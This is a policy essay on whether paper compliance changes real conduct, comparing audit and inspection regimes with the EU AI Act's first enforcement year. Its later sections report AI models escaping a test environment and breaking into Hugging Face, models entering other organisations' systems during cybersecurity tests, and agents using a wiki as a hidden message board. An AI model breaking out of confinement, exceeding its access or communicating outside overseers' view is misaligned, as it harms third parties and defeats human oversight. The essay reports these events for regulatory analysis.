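The federal lottery was a true experiment. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, calls the 3% result highly suggestive because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later anyway. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, and that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose where to inspect.

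The 25% estimate comes from *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) and has a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Most of the underlying studies did not choose workplaces at random, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. Inspectors often visit after an accident, and injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. A benefit below 10% is therefore a safer estimate.

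California also provides a direct test of inspecting documents. Since 1991 the state has required every employer to have an "effective" injury prevention programme, including a written plan that says who is responsible, how the employer will find and correct hazards, and how it will train workers. These requirements are close to what AI laws mean by risk management. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the rule after about 20 years and found no improvement in California's rate of workplace deaths compared with other states.

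Inspectors had to check the programme on almost every visit, but according to the agency's leaders, they often asked only whether the employer had a written plan. The fine for not having one was small. Workplaces receiving their first inspection were no more likely to have a plan in 2011 than in the early years of the rule. Employers may not have known about the rule, or may not have feared a visit. Inspectors visited at most 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so an average workplace could expect a visit about once in 70 years.

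In about 5% of inspections, inspectors went further and cited the employer for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries. Injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes the lead researcher, John Mendeloff, who blamed the programme's limited effect mainly on inspectors who "often did not go beyond a review of the employer's written document". The 20% figure may overstate the effect of the deeper inspections, since many of them followed accidents, and injuries might have fallen anyway. But the theory predicted this contrast. The agency, rule and state were the same in both groups, and injury rates fell where inspectors looked at what the employer did.

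### When a duty to plan changes results

A duty to write plans can work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws in more than a dozen US states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Bennear calls this *management-based regulation* because the law prescribes neither a technology nor a target. A factory had to trace toxic chemicals through its production process, look for ways to use or release less, and set its own goals, but it generally did not have to carry out the plan.

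Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without laws requiring them to plan, before and after the laws took effect. Factories required to plan reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the advantage faded after about six years. One explanation is that managers found savings they had never looked for, such as keeping the solvent they bought from evaporating. Once they had made the easy changes, they would then have found fewer improvements in another round of planning.

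Under these laws, factories had to measure quantities of named chemicals, and a separate federal law already made them publish their releases every year. Managers, neighbours and journalists could use these numbers to see whether a plan was working, whereas the written injury programmes required by California's rule contain no such numbers.

The study's main weakness is that factories reported the published numbers themselves, often from estimates. A factory that fell below the reporting threshold disappeared from the data, which could look like a reduction. States that passed planning laws may also have been putting other pressure on polluters. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence that a law can reduce harm by requiring companies to consider that harm in writing.

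For AI, it favours documents that a vendor can't complete without measuring something, such as the screening tool's error rates for men and women.

### Certificates and follow-through

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is a closer parallel to companies voluntarily following the strictest AI rules everywhere. Companies in many countries adopt it where no law requires it. The standard requires them to set up a system with policies, goals, training and internal checks, but it sets no limit on pollution. An outside certifier, whom the company pays, confirms that the system exists.

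*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by the same researchers, examined about 3,700 facilities and found that joining the standard improved compliance with government regulations. Any benefit is a little surprising, because the standard has poor monitoring and lacks serious penalties. Potoski and Prakash suggest that members value the standard's good name.

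However, Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list at least four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. They also point out that heavy polluters may seek certification to calm public criticism and attract fewer inspections, so certification could even be associated with higher pollution. Because facilities choose whether to seek certification, researchers have to separate the effect of the standard from existing differences between companies that want it and those that don't, and their methods for doing so vary.

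Some of the conflict may come from differences in how thoroughly certified facilities carry out the standard's requirements. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) reports Aravind and Christmann's finding that certified facilities with poor implementation performed no better than uncertified ones. The average for all certified facilities therefore depends on how many of them implemented the standard well, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a facility did.

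Pennsylvania gives employers a discount on their accident insurance if they set up a certified safety committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) found that injury rates did not fall more at participating firms than at others. Rates did fall at firms that had trained their committee members as required, but so many firms received the discount without meeting the training or other requirements that the programme had no detectable effect overall.

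### The implants behind a European certificate

Europe also relies on private certifiers to approve products. The law sets general requirements, and the manufacturer prepares a technical file, declares that the product complies, and puts the CE mark on it. For riskier products, the manufacturer must first hire a *notified body*, a certifier that an EU country has authorised to check the manufacturer's work. The manufacturer can choose one anywhere in the EU and pays its fees. The AI Act uses this model too, although most vendors of hiring tools will assess their own products.

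The model's best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

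For most of that time, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. The patient who brought the case argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. French government inspectors discovered it in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women in about 65 countries had received PIP implants.

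The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. A certifier could therefore meet the procedure's normal requirements without learning what was in the implants. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too, and French and German courts reached different conclusions about TÜV's liability.

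The EU now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

The PIP case is a warning for anyone who relies on European rules outside Europe. PIP exported most of its implants, many to Latin America. The European mark reassured surgeons and patients there, but it meant only that a certifier had approved PIP's paperwork and procedures. We can't tell from one scandal how often certifiers miss fraud, and PIP, unlike most companies, was deliberately deceiving everyone.

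### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 also lets the company choose and pay its auditor. The 18 published audits that *Null Compliance* counted are probably more favourable than those employers did not publish. American regulators have long treated a hiring method as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions findings that many automated hiring tools miss this threshold, so many employers may have had bad results they wanted to hide.

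Nobody has shown that New York's auditors falsify their numbers, as auditors in Gujarat did. They may not need to, since an employer can keep a bad audit to itself. The law requires auditors to measure the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and race, which matters to applicants. But an employer faces no pressure from that measurement if nobody outside the company sees it.

Enforcement has not closed this gap. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.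 The department had particular trouble with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The city could also copy Gujarat's reform by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on employers, and having a second team recalculate some of the results from the original hiring data. These changes still wouldn't reach employers who deny that the law covers them. In Gujarat, about 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no audit, some because they disputed that they had to, and the reform made no clear difference to that share.

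### Why some checks worked

| Scheme | Who paid the checker | What the checker examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The factory | Pollution, often without full sampling | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | A central fund | Pollution, with repeat measurements | Pollution fell |
| California, random inspections | The state | The workplace | Injuries fell by about 9% |
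| California, written injury plans | The state | Often only the plan | No visible effect on deaths statewide |
| ISO 14001 | The company | The management system | Studies disagree |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The quality system | The certifier missed the fraud |
| New York bias audits | The employer | The tool's selection rates | Few employers published an audit |

The company paid the checker in each of the scandals and breakdowns, which fits the experiment in Gujarat. But public funding did not make California's written plans effective, because the state's own inspectors often checked only the document. Examining what the document describes seems to matter at least as much as who pays.

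The pollution-planning laws are a partial exception, since they appear to have worked without close inspection. Their results suggest that public measurements can partly replace inspection, since both let people outside the company find out about the harm. In Gujarat, those outsiders also had to be able to punish it, which is why only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. These schemes differ in industry, country and decade, so comparing them can suggest what matters but can't prove it.

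European regulators cannot choose who audits the screening tool in Ohio or make unannounced inspections there. The vendor could make up for some of this, and give customers more information than another certificate would, by publishing the tool's error rates for Ohio or by paying an auditor a fixed fee and giving it the right to publish whatever it finds.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

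The engineers in Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor because both used the same equipment and units. AI has few such measurements. Hiring tools come closest, since a second auditor can recalculate selection rates from the same records. But two competent teams could easily disagree about whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. The worst harms that safety frameworks cover, such as help with making biological weapons, would also be rare and catastrophic, so nobody can compare their yearly rate before and after an inspection, as Levine did with injuries.

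Factories also change slowly, which may be why the benefits of an inspection lasted for years in California. But an AI vendor can update its model the day after an audit, and all its customers may have the new version within hours, so an annual audit guarantees less about an AI model than about a factory.

Independent auditors would also be harder to find for AI. Gujarat had dozens of licensed audit firms, as well as engineering colleges that could check their work. Few organisations can properly test the most capable AI models, and those that can usually need the developer's cooperation. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer when they need time to learn a client's business. They also note that auditors have more reputation to lose in a market with few firms, but they doubt that this is enough, given recent American financial history.

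AI is easier to check because there are few leading developers, and also because inspectors can repeat tests. An inspector with access to an AI system can run the same test a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, whereas a factory inspector can't restage an accident to see what caused it.

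## Surveys and interviews with people who do compliance work

Compliance staff can report things outsiders cannot measure, such as whether a risk assessment ever stopped a project or whether the sales team overruled the privacy officer. But they may have reasons not to be fully candid, so it matters who asked them and how the researchers found them.

### Violations and improvement in privacy

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a *data protection officer* (DPO), who monitors compliance from inside and should be independent of management. More than 1,000 DPOs and other privacy professionals at European companies answered noyb's 65-question *DPO survey* (2024). The group campaigns for tougher enforcement and had more than 800 privacy cases of its own at the time.

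In the survey, 74% said that regulators who walked into an average company handling user data would find "relevant violations", and 70% wanted regulators to issue clear decisions and enforce the law. But most also believed the GDPR had "significantly improved" how companies handle personal data, and 59% thought most companies "mostly" comply with its core rules.

These answers can be consistent. If a retailer broke ten privacy rules in 2017 and has since fixed seven of those violations, its customers are better off, but an inspector would still find three. The website studies likewise found less tracking of Europeans but some breach on nearly every site. The survey doesn't measure how serious the remaining violations are, since "relevant" could cover anything from a missing contract to the sale of health data.

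According to noyb, even the 59% is too optimistic, because companies failed to answer more than 90% of its requests for personal data fully and on time. But as a campaign group, noyb probably sends many of its requests to companies it already suspects.

Some of the violations seem to start with colleagues who have other priorities. Sales and marketing staff had pressed 46% of respondents to limit compliance, and senior managers had pressed 32%. Fifty-one percent also found it difficult to persuade suppliers from outside Europe to provide compliant products. This is evidence against widespread convergence, because foreign suppliers who built everything to the European standard would need little persuading.

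A survey by regulators got more positive answers. In 2023, 25 of the national privacy authorities in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) questioned organisations and their data protection officers. They received 17,490 responses, including 2,382 from officers, according to IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most officers said they had the means to do their job, and that their employers usually consulted them and followed their opinions "quite well". The EDPB added that too many officers were not in this position.

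Officers replying to the authority that can fine their employer have a reason to sound content, while noyb's followers probably include many discontented officers. Both results could still be accurate, because an employer may follow its officer's advice on most matters and resist it on the few that would cost a lot of money, such as advertising.

In noyb's 2024 survey, 67.4% of respondents said that a fine against their own company would influence its decision-makers to comply more, and 61.5% said the same of a fine against another organisation. Only 23% found the EDPB's guidelines even somewhat influential.

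These answers fit the theory that companies comply when the expected fine is large enough. They also suggest that a regulator can influence many companies by publicly fining a few, but that this influence does not extend to versions sold only outside Europe.

### What ordinary employees noticed

People who work on privacy full time may overestimate how much that work has changed their company. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024), in *GDPR*, asked employees from all departments instead. They recruited British workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had been with the same employer for at least five years, and so had worked there before and after May 2018. In 2022, 273 people took a short survey, and 102 of them then took a longer one. Only three of the 102 worked in legal, risk or compliance departments.

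About 72% of the 102 respondents agreed that their company took more care with personal data than before, and 8% disagreed. Nearly 80% thought the GDPR was worth it on balance. Bureaucracy was the most common answer when they were asked for its biggest disadvantage to their company, but only 23 people mentioned it.

They were much less sure that their company collected less data; 28 agreed, 29 disagreed and 45 did neither. The paper's discussion says that more people agreed than disagreed, but its table shows the reverse. Cloud computing records did show European firms storing less data than expected, which a customer service worker might never notice.

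Buckley and colleagues provide decent evidence that practice changed, at least in how staff handle customers' details. More careful handling makes leaks less likely, but a company can guard its data well and still use it in ways the law forbids. The privacy professionals in noyb's survey are more likely to see such misuse, which may be another reason they report so many violations.

### Which privacy duties seem worth the work

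In a second survey, published in 2026 as *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, noyb asked privacy professionals how much work each part of the GDPR causes and how much it protects people. noyb collected 1,190 responses in July 2025 through social media and its newsletter, and analysed 510 of them, leaving out people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies the GDPR does not cover.

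Respondents rated data security as the most useful duty, followed by the core rules on when and how a company may use personal data. Both cause a fair amount of work. Respondents also valued privacy notices and people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Complying with the right of access took them relatively little time.

They gave low ratings to *impact assessments*, in which a company analyses in writing how a risky project could affect people's privacy. These take a lot of work, and 82% of the professionals at companies that decide how to use data said that risk assessments reach a predefined outcome. Waldman's interviews had described the same problem but didn't show how common it was.

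A company must also sign a contract with every outside firm that handles personal data on its behalf, and 80.4% of respondents considered these contracts hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance". The contracts are meant to give the customer control over the supplier, but 85% said that suppliers often have more market power and dictate the terms. An employer that buys a screening tool from a large vendor could easily end up with the same kind of contract, and so could a small vendor that builds its tool on a large developer's model.

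The survey's figures for hours worked are unreliable. When noyb converted the answers into hours per week, the average total was far more than anyone could work. The ranking of duties is more believable, as long as people exaggerated all of them about equally.

Among respondents at firms with fewer than 250 employees, 43% said they spent more than a fifth of their time on the required records of how the company uses data. The legal exemption from keeping these records is narrow and doesn't cover companies that handle personal data regularly, so many of these firms probably had to keep them. This weakens noyb's claim that the result shows companies keeping such records voluntarily, even when the law exempts them.

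### Developers read the AI Act

The best evidence on how developers react to the AI Act comes from one small company. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a startup whose AI products help train and guide industrial workers. None of its products counts as high-risk, but its leaders decided to prepare for the high-risk duties anyway, so it is a small example of a company following stricter rules than it has to. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer.

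In November 2025, a product owner and seven engineers and developers spent 90 minutes reviewing 14 requirements Jarvers had drawn from the Act. They welcomed the duty to keep logs because they already wanted a tool to trace errors that customers reported. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said after the company installed the tool.

The team already met some of the other duties. The product notified users when they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to write down how. The developers had also designed it to leave decisions to users, which they counted as human oversight.

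In cases like these, a company can truthfully report that it follows the Act even though the Act has changed nothing. The team's opinion also doesn't measure whether users catch the AI's mistakes. The company's follow-up plan included warnings against trusting the AI too much, so its oversight evidently had room to improve.

The developers judged that technical documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance. They put formal risk management in a category called "Money Pit", for work with high effort and low impact. They felt that they already looked for risks whenever they tested or debugged the product, and that the formal process served auditors.

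But the company already had a risk management system and a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. One action after the workshop was to tell the developers about this system. As with some factories certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001, the organisation's certificate was weak evidence of how people worked day to day.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think developers take a duty seriously when they can see how it helps users or improves the product. Afterwards, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil". But the study followed the company for only eight weeks, so the change in attitude may not have lasted.

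### Responsible AI work at larger companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, mostly based on interviews, of people who try to make AI fair, safe or transparent inside companies. In the early studies, this work often depended on a few volunteers. By 2023, many companies had created dedicated jobs and made fairness tests and documentation routine.

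A few of the studies covered regulated fields, including human resources. Companies in those fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. A vendor of screening tools could therefore have one testing policy covering both Munich and Ohio without employing anyone in either place who knows how to run the test.

Deng and colleagues warn that "symbolic compliance", essentially paper compliance, may already be emerging in AI. Their warning draws on Edelman and Waldman, so it is only partly independent support for those scholars' theory. The new evidence is mainly that practitioners in several studies feared their work was turning into box-ticking.

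The review also suggests that documentation is sometimes more useful than the startup's developers thought. Several early studies found that teams without it struggled to pass on knowledge or explain a model's results. Eight people who built a product together have less need to write things down than a large company whose teams hand work to one another.

### Where the privacy and AI lists agree

| | Privacy professionals (noyb) | AI developers (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos) |
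|---|---|---|
| Useful | Data security, core rules on using data, privacy notices, people's access to their data | Logs, telling users about AI, human oversight, instructions for use |
| Little benefit for the effort | Impact assessments, supplier contracts, rules on sending data abroad | Technical documentation, formal risk management, data governance |

The lists are surprisingly similar. Both groups value duties that inform users or help the system work properly. Some of those duties produce documents, such as privacy notices and instructions, but these have readers who might act on them. The documents that staff dislike mostly go to auditors or into a file.

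Both groups also regard formal risk assessment as paperwork, which is a concern for the AI Act because it relies heavily on companies assessing their own risks. Privacy professionals say the company has decided the result in advance, in which case the assessment protects no one. The developers, however, say they find the risks without it, which would make the formal process redundant but leave users no worse off.

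Privacy professionals rated how well each duty protects the public, while the developers thought mostly about their product. The developers may therefore undervalue documents that let an outsider find faults they missed. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs such evidence.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected documentation duties to spread abroad more easily than human oversight. If the lists are roughly right, Ohio may therefore get more of what staff call paperwork and less of what they find useful. Logging is an encouraging exception because it is easy to extend and developers want it for their own reasons.

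### Whether compliance takes staff away from safety

None of these studies measured whether AI developers have moved safety staff to compliance work, and public figures are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the workshop, where seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. Product quality overlaps with safety, but it isn't clear from their answers which tasks lost time or how much.

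More than 120 of the 161 interview studies report that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Companies assigned engineers to build models first, which left few people to test for fairness. A legal duty may bring in staff at such companies, because practitioners often cite current or expected regulation when they ask managers for resources. The new staff might run tests or only fill in forms.

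It is unclear whether any of this applies to the developers of the most capable models. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study, and most of the work they reviewed predates generative AI or does not cover it.

### Who answered, and about whom

People who follow a privacy campaign group probably care more about privacy than their colleagues. Most respondents to noyb's 2026 survey also worked for organisations with at least 500 employees, and Ireland, Denmark and Germany were overrepresented. A company that ignores the GDPR altogether may have no privacy officer to answer a survey, so the results may look better than they should. The startup was also unusual because it had two certificates and let its staff spend paid time on rules that did not yet apply to it.

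Privacy professionals' support for stricter enforcement is unsurprising, since it would make them more valuable to their employers. They also rated their role as useful and not much work, but noyb warns that this result may be biased. Answers that go against the respondent's interest deserve more trust. The 82% who called risk assessments predetermined were admitting that part of their profession's work achieves little. The startup's developers had reason to be polite about governance in front of the colleague responsible for it, so their criticism of documentation is more convincing than their praise for the workshop.

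Five of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research. The review's advice that regulators rely less on exhaustive reporting would suit a company like Microsoft, although its finding that companies understaff responsible AI work is less flattering.

Another weakness of the 74% figure is that the question was about an average company. A consultant may have seen dozens of companies from the inside, but an officer who has worked for only one is partly guessing about the rest. Some officers may have assumed that other companies are worse than their own, while others may have described their own employer's faults without saying so. Asking officers whether a risk assessment had made their own company change or drop a project in the past year would have produced better evidence.

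## The record of the EU AI Act so far

The AI Act has a much shorter record than the GDPR. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, and its rules for high-risk products such as the résumé screener don't apply yet. The record so far consists of some documents that developers have published, a few months of official letters, and a handful of products that differ by country.

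### Documents, processes and conduct

The Act's main duties demand quite different things from a company.

| Type | Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Technical documentation, summary of training data | Makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Document | Technical file, instructions for customers | Vendors of high-risk systems | December 2027 |
| Process | Risk management, monitoring after sale | Vendors of high-risk systems | December 2027 |
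| Conduct | Testing for severe risks and reducing them | Makers of the most capable models | August 2025 |
| Conduct | Human oversight | Vendors and users of high-risk systems | December 2027 |
| Conduct | Bans on certain uses | Everyone the Act covers | February 2025 |

The types overlap. To summarise its training data, a developer has to find out what the data contains. Human oversight looks like conduct, but the screening tool's vendor contributes by building in a way to intervene and writing instructions, while the employer has to do the reviewing.

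One commitment in the Code of Practice contains all three types. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must produce a document, its safety framework, stating who is responsible for overseeing and managing risk. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", a form of conduct that outsiders can hardly check. The study offers a detailed checklist only for the written allocation of responsibilities, which it identifies as the part most in need of clarification. A company could easily complete that checklist while neglecting its risk culture.

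### When the strictest regime loosens

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, postponed them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Since 2 December 2026, the package has also banned "nudification" apps and other AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

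The postponement makes vendors of hiring tools less likely to apply the EU rules everywhere. A vendor that hasn't started complying has no European version to extend to other markets, so job applicants in Ohio may wait longer for safeguards even though US law hasn't changed. Vendors that have already finished the work may keep the logs but delay using human reviewers.

For some products, the EU's rules are no longer the strictest in force. New York City's law on bias audits already applies to employers there, while the Act's requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

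Other governments are unlikely to adopt similarly strict rules soon. CEPA found that few countries were copying the Act. South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's language on risk, but it makes outside certification optional and caps fines at about €21,000.

European regulators were not ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for market supervision, though the deadline was August 2025. Even on the original timetable, then, vendors in many countries might have had little to fear from inspectors.

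### How the AI Office supervises developers

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. In these talks, which began in 2025, the Office's staff question developers about how they assess and reduce severe risks, and use stronger powers only if talking isn't enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have improved developers' tests or only the way developers describe them.

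*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the stronger powers in escalating order. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can impose fines, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

| Step | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
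| Compliance dialogues | Since 2025 |
| Formal requests for information | Since 24 August 2026 |
| Formal evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Order to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | None announced |
| Fine | None announced |

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Other questions concerned copyright.

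Those are mostly questions about conduct, but the Commission did not ask every developer. Virkkunen said it had left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them. This saves effort on both sides, but it may also mean that the developers with the most capable models answer informally. The Act's fine for misleading answers to formal requests probably doesn't cover informal answers.

Two accidents tested this approach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained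 that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The officials were better placed than Benifei to know, though they also had a reason to avoid looking uninformed.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October. It made the request after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office evidently does not accept every document it is given, which is weak evidence against the fear that regulators will treat polished paperwork as compliance.

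By late November the Commission had followed up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, which include how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. Of the questions in the public record, these come closest to addressing safety in practice. But the companies answer them in writing, and California's safety inspectors learned little by reading employers' injury plans. An open letter that Uuk describes makes a similar point about AI, urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as their test results.

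The EU has at least gained access to some models. Earlier in 2026 it relied on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered to let officials examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic was slower to open its Mythos model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that the Commission would obtain access if needed once its enforcement powers began (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The prospect of being forced to give access may have helped, although OpenAI had offered access to a model months before the EU could require it.

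Cornelißen also describes a problem with incident reports. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed a report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the use of the wiki for weeks. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, but he would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported promptly enough.

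Bloomberg has reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission, quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says it has only requested information and is assessing the answers. The lack of fines after four months means little. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining similar powers under its platform law, but imposed no fines in those cases during the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

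### Accidents before release

A legal dispute over the Act's scope could matter more than staffing. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

Supporters of enforcement have two replies. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of the models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its maker had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. DIGITAL SME's argument is stronger for a released model than for one that exists only in the laboratory.

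If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could fully comply with the Act in every country and still have accidents like these. An unreleased model in California can damage a computer in Ohio or Munich over the internet, so where a company sells the model has little to do with who is harmed.

### The training data summaries

The clearest change since the Act took effect is that every maker of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

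Developers were slow to publish the training data summaries that the Act requires. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three companies had released new models without a summary, despite having promised one by signing the Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in April 2026, eight months after the duty began. But by 7 August, five days after fines became possible, researchers had located 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Websites had similarly rushed to update their privacy policies in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

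Those researchers work at AIAL, a Dublin group that studies accountability in AI. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), they graded 38 of the summaries. Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer named the websites it collected data from, although the official template calls for them. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so an author can't check whether her work was in it.

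By AIAL's preliminary count, about 20 models had no summary. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if it is a version of a model that already has one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary.

AIAL concludes that most developers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The grades show that the summaries are vague, but not that developers are trying to evade their obligations. Part of the vagueness comes from the template, which Open Future criticises for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. Developers also face copyright lawsuits, so their lawyers are unlikely to encourage them to list the websites they copied. Even if these reasons explain the vagueness, authors still can't use the summaries.

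People outside the EU can also read the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires, at no extra cost to companies. The Act isn't solely responsible for this disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that California's AB 2013 requires similar summaries. Even a perfect summary would be more useful to authors than to people worried that a model might break into a hospital's computers.

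### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies in this position can expect more requests for information.

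Signing the Code commits a developer to follow it but requires little of it at first. Borak mentions recent hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed, and Meta, the best-known company to refuse. Three companies are too few to compare signatories with non-signatories, and signatories may disclose more incidents because they have promised to report them. Still, a customer would be unwise to treat a signature as proof that a developer keeps its models under control.

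### Products that differ by country

Some companies have held products back from Europe. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. In 2024, Meta barred people and companies based in the EU from licensing the versions of its Llama 3.2 model that can read images, after complaining about unpredictable regulation there.

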